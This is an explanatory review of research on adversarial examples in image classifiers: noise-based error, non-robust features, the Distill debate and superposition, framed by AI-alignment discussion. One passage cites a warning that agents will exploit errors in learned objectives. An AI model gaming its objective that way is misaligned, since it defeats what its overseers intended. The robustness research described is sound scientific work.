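Another commenter replied that this should depend on the shape of the errors, and compared the inputs to a white sheet and the errors to red dots on it. Test error is the chance that a dart hits red, and vulnerability is how close a dart that lands on white is to the nearest red. Many tiny dots put red near everything, whereas a few big dots with the same total area leave most of the sheet far from red. The commenter added that the picture might mislead in high dimensions. On a sphere it does, because even a single big dot reaches almost to the equator.

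But photographs and digits are not spread evenly over a sphere, and for them the objection has force. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST by constructing an imaginary set of errors that contained 1% of the digits, all lying far out in the direction along which the digits vary most. The average digit was 6.59 away from this set. A real convolutional network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were at an average distance of 1.3, so it was about five times as vulnerable as its error rate required. The direction in which errors lie can matter far more than how frequent they are. A second imaginary set, along a direction in which digits hardly vary, held only 0.01% of the digits, yet the average digit was 0.084 away from it.

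Adversarial training is also hard to reconcile with the one-problem view. It made Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network less accurate on unaltered images but much more accurate under PGD attack. If vulnerability were just test error, it should not have fallen while test error rose.

The discussion in the thread also covered the implications for research priorities. If the problems were the same, making models more accurate would also make them safer, and the usual distinction between capabilities and safety research would matter much less. The commenter with the red dots gave the extreme version of this view, in which all advances in software are good and all advances in hardware are bad.

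### Errors in random noise

A better-supported version of the argument uses error on noisy images instead of ordinary test error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the fact that image classifiers do much worse than people on pictures with visible random noise added. They asked how close to a picture the nearest misclassified version should be, given how often a model misclassifies noisy ones.

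For a linear classifier the answer is exact. Add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, and suppose the model gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 away. A model that fails on one noisy copy in a hundred must therefore have an error more than 20 times closer to the original than those copies are.

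Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against several of them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network failed 1% of the time and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts, so an oddly shaped decision boundary was not needed to explain the adversarial examples.

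A theorem about the noisy copies, not the original image, shows that if any model gets a share μ of the copies wrong, at least half of them must lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit, so they could not have become much more robust around noisy images without making fewer mistakes on them.

Training results gave further support. Adding noise to the training images made networks moderately more resistant to PGD, and adversarial training made them better at classifying noisy images. One CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 overfit, reaching 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. More data might close that gap.

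Ford and colleagues report exceptions to the link. Of the networks they compared with the formula, the adversarially trained one fit it worst, and its errors were further away than the formula predicted from its performance in noise. On MNIST, adversarial training increased robustness to small perturbations without improving performance in noise. Adversarial training did not help with every kind of image damage either. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 55.3% on pictures with severely altered contrast, against 85.7% for an ordinary one, and it also did worse on fog.

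This explanation makes adversarial examples less surprising, but it doesn't make the underlying fault any smaller. People can recognize objects through the noise and the network can't, so its errors on noisy pictures are evidence that it hasn't learned the human concept. Ford and colleagues found a striking case by accident. An ImageNet network classified 57% of heavily noised pictures correctly when they added the noise directly, but 10% when it read the same kind of pictures from compressed JPEG files, a difference people can barely see. Their work mainly connects adversarial examples to distribution shift, which is a wider problem than the one they set out to explain.

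### Convolutional networks and pixels

The 2018 thread had begun with a commenter's suggestion that people worried about AI should compare the methods that might replace deep learning. The commenter asked whether anyone had spent even five minutes on how vulnerable gcForest, a method built from decision trees, was likely to be to adversarial examples. Someone answered yes, and said that deep learning "is not unusually susceptible". The first commenter doubted this, because deep networks seemed vulnerable on account of being so nearly linear, and trees are not. The commenter also argued that if the only way to fool a forest was to alter a digit until it really became another digit, then the forest had no flaw.

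Others then produced evidence that decision trees are vulnerable too. Wei Dai linked to a paper that found random forests and boosted trees "extremely susceptible to evasions" on handwritten digits, and its charts were read in the thread as showing that the random forest did much worse than the neural network. Another participant pointed to work in which adversarial examples made for neural networks also fooled decision trees, but cautioned that trees perform poorly on most of the tasks where people study the problem. That limits the comparison, but if trees have the fault, convolution can't be the only cause.

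Newer deep learning architectures have changed the errors more than they have removed them. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* said that adversarial examples "definitely still exist" for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, but look less weird to people because these models rely more on shape and less on texture. So some of the strangeness of adversarial examples, though not the vulnerability itself, may well be specific to convolutional networks.

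The version of the argument that blames pixels is stronger, because the decision trees in those experiments also took pixels as input. The spheres are not images, which counts against blaming images specifically, but like photographs they give an attacker many continuous values to change. Biggio and colleagues' malware detectors are harder to explain this way, because the attacker could only add keywords to a file.

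In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Goodfellow and three coauthors argued instead that the fault extends even beyond learned functions. An attacker may be able to fool a hand-coded classifier, and camouflage fools people. They treated adversarial robustness as one instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. This broad view makes adversarial examples weaker evidence against deep learning in particular, but it also accepts the point about optimization on which the general-misalignment argument depends.

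### Realistic attackers and talk of "doom"

The same paper argued that few real attackers need invisible changes, which is a different reason to think the problem is narrow. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers want to see the match and will put up with a cropped picture or a film of a television screen. Gilmer, Goodfellow and the others called the settings in most papers on defenses "toy games" that did not relate to any specific security concern.

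Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, summarized the paper for an AI alignment newsletter in 2018 and named it his favourite of the year. He wrote that it "handily counteracts" much of the press coverage and lab publicity that predicted "doom" from adversarial examples. He noted that some attackers can submit an unaltered input that the model already gets wrong. A defense that lowers standard accuracy may therefore make a system less secure, since harmless inputs are far more common than hostile ones. He saw robustness to small perturbations as a simplified problem to work on before realistic ones.

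*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, warned that agents would exploit errors in learned objectives. This is mostly compatible with his earlier position, though it looks like a reversal. He was still telling researchers to look beyond small perturbations, but he now had a different adversary in mind. The 2018 argument concerns people with something to gain, who usually have easier methods than altering pixels. We can infer little about an optimizer that is maximizing a learned score from evidence that criminals don't bother with adversarial examples.

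### The reading that models do not understand

Critics of deep learning such as François Chollet and Gary Marcus are associated with a third reading, on which adversarial examples show that networks do not understand what they classify. In their work on the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues wrote that a network can generalize impressively while "misunderstanding" its task, and calculated that in 2,000 dimensions a model could ignore 62% of the input and still err only about once in 10¹⁴ cases. On both this reading and the general-misalignment reading, the network has learned the wrong rule. But a system that understands nothing is a poor candidate for a dangerous planner, so the third reading suggests that deep learning will run into limits, whereas the general-misalignment worry is that capability will grow and the wrong rule will remain. The third reading is also harder to test, because its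 supporters would have to say what result would count as understanding. Robust accuracy alone can't be the standard if people also have adversarial examples, and few people would say that the simple spheres network began to understand spheres when enough data made it perfectly robust.

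## Non-robust features: the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues

The results on spheres and noisy images trace adversarial examples back to errors that a classifier makes anyway, but they don't explain why it makes them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause is faint patterns in photographs, which people cannot see but which do predict the right label. On this account, a classifier trained for accuracy learns something true about its data when it learns to use these patterns, but an attacker can reverse them with a small perturbation.

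The group worked at MIT and included Mądry. In their best-known experiment, they trained networks on pictures that almost all seemed mislabeled. The networks then classified ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a picture looks. They rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, to make features comparable.

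A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change to each input:

E[ inf over δ ∈ Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those within a budget ε, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Under attack, its correlation with the label turns negative, so it points a classifier towards the wrong answer.

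A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight w_f, adds up the results and a constant b, and answers with the sign of the total. Standard training, in its simplest form, minimizes

−E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ].

Each feature enters this loss only through w_f · E[y · f(x)], its weight times its usefulness. Robust usefulness doesn't appear in the loss, so two equally useful features lower it equally, even if one survives every allowed perturbation and a perturbation can reverse the other. Standard training therefore doesn't favor ears or a tail over equally useful non-robust features. Adversarial training does separate the two kinds of feature, because a non-robust feature counts against the right answer on perturbed inputs.

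For tasks with more than two classes, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines features class by class. A feature for one class is non-robust if a small perturbation makes it correlate with another class instead.

The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature covers some features that the idea behind it does not. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) showed that combining a useful, robust pattern with a fragile one that predicts nothing can produce a feature that meets the definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but argue that their experiments rule out such features as the explanation for their results.

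### An example with 1,001 features

A classifier can be more accurate when it relies on fragile features than when it relies on a robust one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task that shows this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, say 1,000, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 · y and variance 1.

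A single weak feature is almost worthless, since its sign matches the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 1,000 still has mean 0.1 · y, but its standard deviation shrinks to 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032. The sign of the average is therefore right with probability

Φ(0.1 / 0.032) ≈ Φ(3.16) ≈ 99.9%,

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the average, because the strong feature alone gives only 95%.

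Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.2, a fifth of a weak feature's standard deviation. Shifting each weak feature by 0.2 against the label moves its mean from 0.1 · y to −0.1 · y, and the sign of their average then matches the label only Φ(−3.16) ≈ 0.1% of the time. The same shift moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.8 or from −1 to −0.8, which leaves its sign unchanged.

| What the classifier uses | Unaltered inputs | After a shift of 0.2 |
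|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| One weak feature | 54% | 46% |
| The average of 1,000 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can have both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy on this task, however it combines the features. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.9% has at most 1.9%.

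The number 19 comes from 95/5. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the other class, so an altered input whose strong feature is right looks like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must assign both to the same class. The first kind makes up 95% of altered inputs, while the second makes up only 5% of unaltered ones. For each percentage point of standard accuracy the classifier gains by relying on the weak features in these cases, it loses 19 points of robust accuracy.

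Unlike overfitting, this fault would remain however much data was used for training, because even the most accurate classifier possible for this task is fragile. But accuracy and robustness conflict here because Tsipras and colleagues made the task's strong feature imperfect. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task that has a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust solution. Standard training still produces a fragile classifier on that task, while adversarial training produces the robust one. People recognize photographs well despite small perturbations, which suggests that real images may be more like this second task. However, Tsipras and colleagues note that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

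Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a geometric version, in which the two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points centred on μ and −μ. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one coordinate has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.0025. Their weights are 1 and 40, and a point at the centre of the positive cloud scores 1 + 4 = 5. Moving it by 0.2 along the first coordinate lowers the score by 0.2, but the same move along the second lowers it by 8 and changes the predicted class. Within each class, 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation along the first coordinate and four standard deviations along the second. A person who measures distance the same way along both coordinates sees two equally small changes. Ilyas and colleagues call this a misalignment between the human notion of a small change and the geometry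 of the data. In their analysis, adversarial training makes the classifier act as if every coordinate varied more than it does, which reduces the weight on the most sensitive coordinates.

### Removing the non-robust features

If standard training picks up whatever features are useful, it should produce a robust classifier from data in which only robust features are useful. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so they used the values in a trained network's last layer before the output. They built the "robustified" training set in four steps.

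1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. Take a training image, say of a frog, and a second training image picked at random without regard to its label.
3. Adjust the pixels of the second image until the network's features for it nearly match its features for the frog.
4. Label the result "frog", and repeat for every image in the training set.

Whatever remains of the random starting image is unrelated to the label, so a new network should learn only from the robust network's features. The researchers trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with budgets measured in the Euclidean norm. A budget of 0.5, spread evenly across an image, changes each colour value by about 1% of its range.

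| Training set and method | Unaltered images | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robustified, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Control, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The researchers made the control set by the same procedure, but with a first network that had undergone ordinary training. Ordinary training on this set produced almost no robustness, so the procedure alone doesn't account for the 48.2%. The researchers got the same results when the new network had a different architecture, so its parameters could not have been a copy of the first network's. This addresses the worry that the new pictures might encode those parameters. They also attacked the robustified network with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a second method, and its accuracy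 fell by no more than 2%.

The control pictures mostly resemble the random images they started from, so many of their labels look wrong to a person. Training on them still gave 87.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Training on robustified data achieved only part of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, 21.9% against 70.9% at the larger budget. One reason is that the robustified images differ from real ones. At the smaller budget, one network trained on them had a robust accuracy of 77% on its training images, 62% on robustified versions of the test images and 48% on the real test images. The experiment shows that changing the data alone can make ordinary training produce a more robust model, but it doesn't remove the need for adversarial training, because it required an adversarially trained network to begin with.

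### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and chose a target label for each training image. They used PGD to perturb each image, within a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, until the network assigned it the target label, then saved the altered image with that label. A slightly altered photograph of a dog might be labeled "frog", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these altered images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

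They chose the targets at random for one training set. For the other, they used a fixed permutation that gave each class the label of the next, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every frog was labeled "horse".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, permuted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

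Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random targets, what a person sees in a picture is unrelated to its label, so the network must have learned from the perturbations. But a perturbation can also slightly strengthen a robust feature. For example, suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can change it by up to 0.1. Under random targets, the feature starts out unrelated to the new labels, and the attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards each target. A network can learn from that faint correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy with random targets.

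The permuted targets control for such leakage. If cats and dogs swap labels, every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, and the same attack only moves its feature from −1 to −0.9. A network that learns from this feature will associate it with the wrong label and call real dogs cats, so relying on visible evidence lowers its score on the original test. This also answers Goh's point about mixed features. If only the useless part of each mixture had been fragile, the useful part would have stayed attached to the wrong label and the new network would have failed on real photographs.

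Ilyas and colleagues also tested the network on photographs relabelled with the same permutation, to measure how far it had learned to match visible features to the wrong labels. It scored 16.2% on these, against 43.7% with the true labels. They then repeated the construction using an adversarially trained network as the source of the perturbations. This time the new network scored higher with the permuted labels (65.5%) than with the true ones (5.8%). The effect therefore depends on the perturbations coming from a network that uses non-robust features, not just on small perturbations and wrong labels.

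The networks still reached 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, after training with random targets and 44% after training with permuted ones. These scores are harder to attribute to researchers having unwittingly tuned their methods to the original CIFAR-10 test images over the years. In *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*, Mądry presented a simpler version of the experiment with only cats and dogs, in which every training picture was labelled as the other animal. The new network classified 78% of real test pictures correctly, whereas one that had learned from the animals' appearance would have scored below 50%.

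These experiments held up, unlike much work on adversarial examples, where a weak attack can easily mislead even careful researchers. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, and each reproduced the results with his own code.

The strength of the effect varied, though. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the permuted version with a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm. His network scored 23.7% with the true labels but 40.4% with the permuted ones, so it relied more on what people can see. With a Euclidean budget of 2.5, the scores were 33.2% and 27.3%. It is well established that the perturbations carry information about real photographs, but whether a network relies more on that information than on visible evidence depends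 on the attack and the training set-up.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

If non-robust features belong to the data, two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses them for one network will then reverse them for the other. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted this about their artificial task, where any accurate classifier must rely on the weak features. Shifting all of those features against the label therefore fools every such classifier, even if no two trained on the same examples. Shared features would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, and why separately trained networks should resemble one another, as Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed.

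Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation with five architectures. They trained each one on the permuted-target pictures made with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and measured its accuracy on real photographs. High accuracy should mean that the architecture readily learns the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks with the same five architectures. The architectures that learned more from the mislabeled pictures were also easier to fool. The relationship held when the researchers counted only cases where the network gave the exact label the attacker wanted.

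Five architectures is a small sample, and they could differ in some other way that affects both measurements. Nakkiran ran a sharper test. He built adversarial examples that almost never transfer between networks, and new networks trained on them learned almost nothing about real photographs. He concluded that some adversarial examples are bugs, but his results also support the view that adversarial examples transfer because networks learn the same features.

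### Two worlds, and what the authors did not claim

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, described two possible "worlds". In the first, a perturbation moves the image in a direction that is useless for classification but to which the model is far too sensitive. In the second, it changes features that help to classify ordinary images. The first would be good news, because better models with less overfitting might lose the excess sensitivity. But in that world, a network trained on the mislabeled pictures would learn a useless pattern and fail on real photographs. The networks did learn to classify real photographs, so at least some adversarial examples must belong to the second world.

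Engstrom and colleagues argued that fixing every bug will not make models robust as long as useful non-robust features exist. The title of the 2019 paper suggests more than this, and they listed two claims they had not meant to make. One was that adversarial examples can never be bugs. Overfitting and high dimension can also produce adversarial examples, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that don't rely on non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

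They also did not claim that the dataset alone is responsible, since a dataset may contain useful non-robust features that only some architectures can learn. But they rejected any explanation that blames one ingredient of training, such as the ResNet architecture or stochastic gradient descent, regardless of the data, because networks with all the usual ingredients had become fairly robust when trained on the robustified set.

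### Alignment with people

Mądry gave a talk on this work titled "Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment", and Santurkar (2020) taught an MIT tutorial with the same title. In one set of slides, Mądry replaced "dog" and "cat" with the made-up words "tap" and "toc", and the photographs with patterns that mean nothing to a viewer. Somebody who had to learn the two classes from examples would have no reason to dismiss a faint pattern that predicts the label. We dismiss it in real photographs only because we already know what a dog is. He concluded that adversarial examples are largely a "human phenomenon", and that nothing in standard training favours the human way of classifying.

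Supporters of the general-misalignment reading had not shown what a model learns instead of the intended concept, and these experiments gave them a mechanism. The model does what it was trained to do, but it uses signals people cannot see. The definitions are not specific to images, so the same could happen wherever the training objective rewards prediction and the data contain fragile but useful patterns. This also explains why ordinary testing misses the problem, since held-out photographs contain the same invisible patterns and a model that uses them scores better. The mechanism is also evidence against the idea that greater accuracy will bring robustness, because these features help make the models accurate.

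Mądry also concluded that if a model relies on patterns that mean nothing to us, any sensible-looking explanation of its answers must leave some of those patterns out. To get explanations that are both readable and true, researchers would have to change how the model is trained, for instance through adversarial training, which restricts the features it can use. In *Are All Features Created Equal?*, Mądry has the adversary stand for a human critic who decides which changes to an image should not matter.

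A fault that comes from the choice of features may be fixable by choosing better ones, which gives some support to the narrow-defect reading. The evidence also comes only from photographs, and other kinds of data may contain few useful non-robust features or none. Engstrom and colleagues called human alignment the focus of their work, but they meant whether models rely on patterns that people can perceive, not which goals a system pursues. A classifier that relies on imperceptible patterns to recognize dogs is still doing its intended task.

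## Bugs or features: objections and rival explanations

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, with replies from the MIT group. The commenters did not dispute that a network can learn to recognize ordinary photographs from pictures that look mislabeled, but they debated what this proves. Nakkiran doubted that all adversarial examples rely on useful features, and Goh checked whether visible evidence had leaked into the training pictures. Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the network could have learned without any perturbations.

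### Adversarial examples without useful features

PGD changes an image in whatever way moves the network towards the target label, and some of those changes may be meaningful. An attack that turns a dog into a "plane", for example, might make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted perturbations with no such content. He attacked one network while pushing ten others, trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures from different random starts, to keep answering correctly. If f is the network under attack, fᵢ is one of the ten others and y is the true label of picture x, each step lowers

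L(f, x, target label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y).

A perturbation that adds real evidence for the target class would mislead the other ten as well, so the second term discourages it.

With a budget of 8/255, this attack fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for PGD. A newly trained network gave the target label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the permuted-label experiment with his own perturbations. The network trained on these perturbed images scored 2.5% on real photographs with their true labels and 75.9% with the permuted labels, so it had learned from what people can see and nothing useful from the perturbations.

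Nakkiran also built a dataset in which, he argued, every useful feature is robust. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white, with slight random noise in every pixel, and a tenth of the pictures carry the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier can tell the two apart even after every pixel shifts by up to 0.9. He trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A shift of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so it became fragile only as it memorized the wrong labels.

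Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results, since they had never claimed that useful features explain every adversarial example. They thought the first result even supported their case, because Nakkiran's perturbations barely transfer and models learn almost nothing from them, which fits the trend Engstrom's group had found across five architectures.

Rohin Shah, who summarized the exchange for a newsletter on AI alignment, was more confident in the thesis than its authors. Engstrom and colleagues had said only that fixing the bugs would not be enough to make models robust. Shah pointed out that the best possible classifier would score only 90% on the black and white squares, so a network that matches 99.9% of the labels must be overfitting. He expected most bugs of this kind to disappear with large and varied datasets, but adversarial examples to persist because models use different features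 from people.

### Leakage and distillation

An attack towards a random target can slightly strengthen a visible feature, and Goh measured how much a classifier could learn from this effect alone. He took ten features from a linear classifier whose robustness he could prove rather than estimate with attacks, and trained a new linear classifier on only those features. It scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set with random targets and 6.8% with permuted targets, compared with 10% for guessing.

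Goh compared the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, which appears to be the score on Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 score was 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share of the random-target result than he suggested, and a nonlinear classifier might have found still more leakage. The permuted result is much less vulnerable to this objection. Goh thought it plausible that non-robust features account for most of that result, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had created the permuted set partly to rule out leakage.

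Wallace used unaltered pictures. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 only until it classified about 63% of pictures correctly, had it label the 50,000 training pictures, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labeled pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labeled "8". A second network trained on the labeled clothing classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly, although its training data included no pictures of digits.

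Wallace explained the result of Ilyas and colleagues as distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Even a trained network's wrong answers carry information about how it classifies, and a second network can partly recover the first from them. On this account, the experiment works because a trained network was used to match pictures to labels, and it would provide little evidence about perturbations themselves.

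Engstrom and colleagues replied that features pass from one network to the other, as they had originally hypothesized. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse in a field a "frog". The new network learns the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. Agreement with a trained network isn't enough to make labels useful for training. The labels on Nakkiran's perturbed pictures also agreed with the network he attacked, and the new network learned nothing useful from them.

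Something useful seems to pass between the networks. The evidence that the features are invisible comes from the permuted set. Learning from wrong labels doesn't show this by itself, because a network could also learn from a visible feature, such as a green background.

### Other ways of learning

Ilyas and colleagues called a feature useful if it predicts the label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered this test too easy, since a meaningless mark stamped on every training picture of a frog would predict "frog" too. They proposed that a real feature should also help a network that learns in a different way.

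Li and colleagues made robust and non-robust versions of two image collections, following the earlier procedure, and trained networks on them by four methods. One was ordinary supervised training with labels. The other three use no labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same picture, masked image modeling fills in hidden patches, and a diffusion model removes added noise. For each network, they then fitted a linear classifier to its internal representation and divided the classifier's accuracy by what the same method achieved on the original pictures.

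On CIFAR-10, the robust version kept at least 79% of the normal accuracy with every method. The non-robust version kept 43% with contrastive learning and 31% with the worst of the four methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the non-robust version kept 65% under supervised training but no more than about 14% with contrastive learning or a diffusion model. Adversarial examples made for one kind of network also rarely fooled another kind. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

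This result is a good reason to doubt that the features are a property of the data alone, independent of the network's training task. But the test puts them at a disadvantage, because training without labels does little to preserve faint patterns, even those that predict the labels well. The features also came from supervised networks, so the result leaves open whether other methods produce fragile features of their own.

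Li and colleagues' second objection was that networks trained on the "robustified" pictures had little robustness to AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, in the maximum norm. Part of the disagreement with Ilyas and colleagues comes from how large a perturbation each test allowed. The earlier tests allowed a Euclidean distance of 0.5, whereas a limit of 8/255 in the maximum norm allows a Euclidean distance of up to √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.7.

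### Measuring the share of bugs

If some adversarial examples are bugs and others use real features, it matters how common each kind is. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, from January 2026, describes a way to count them. The researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged their outputs. They measured how far this average moved between the original picture and the altered one, then divided by the typical distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes. For a picture of a dog altered to be classified as a frog, a score near 1 means that the alteration moved the average about as far as replacing the dog with a real frog typically would. A score near 0 means that the attack worked only on the original network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

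They checked the measure by applying the flips, crops, small rotations and color changes used in training. After these changes, ordinary PGD examples kept their false label 95% of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method went back to the true label 86% of the time, which suggests that they depend on quirks of one network.

The table shows the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimization, a training method for finding parameters where the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly.

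| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost none of the successful attacks on an ordinary network are bugs. This fits Shah's view, but it shows only what PGD tends to find, not how many bugs exist. Nakkiran's attack found one for nearly every picture. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs but left the features as fragile as before. The average perturbation needed to manipulate the features was 0.013 in the maximum norm with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

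The researchers also tested a network trained on the robustified pictures. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0%, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained network, but fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks were bugs. The network had gone back to using non-robust features. The researchers argue that the pictures do not determine how a network will process them, so a dataset cannot ensure that it uses robust features. The features learned through adversarial training can still be a source of robustness, but the result weakens the hope of getting robustness from the data alone.

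A weakness of the measure is its assumption that transfer indicates a real feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* acknowledges that this assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets. If networks trained on the same data can share a fault that predicts nothing, the measure will count that fault as a feature.

### Superposition

Superposition, a term from interpretability research, is one way networks could come to share such a fault. In that field, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, a feature is something the network represents internally, such as "fur" or "text in French", usually as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with 512 values has room for 512 perpendicular directions, and features on perpendicular directions don't affect one another. Superposition is when a network stores more features than that by letting their directions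 overlap.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the standard account of the cost. If feature i is active with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, then reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ).

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from all the others. Suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features. An ordinary picture activates only a few of them, so the interference is small. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as much as a fully active "cat" feature would. Goodfellow and colleagues described small changes adding up in the same way across pixels, but here they add up across features inside the network.

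Elhage and colleagues proposed the link to adversarial examples in 2022, after finding that small artificial networks became more vulnerable as they packed more features into each dimension. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, was not persuaded. In a 2023 review of the evidence, he called adversarial examples "definitively" features, although his full argument placed the truth somewhere in between. He relied mainly on the mislabeled-picture experiment, which he thought the bug view could hardly explain. He also noted that Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to get bugs, so attacks don't find them by default. Other work had found features in image data that were predictive but meaningless to people, using a mathematical approximation of very wide networks instead of training a particular one. Casper counted this as weak evidence for the feature view. He didn't count transfer for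 either side, since two networks trained on the same data could learn the same bug.

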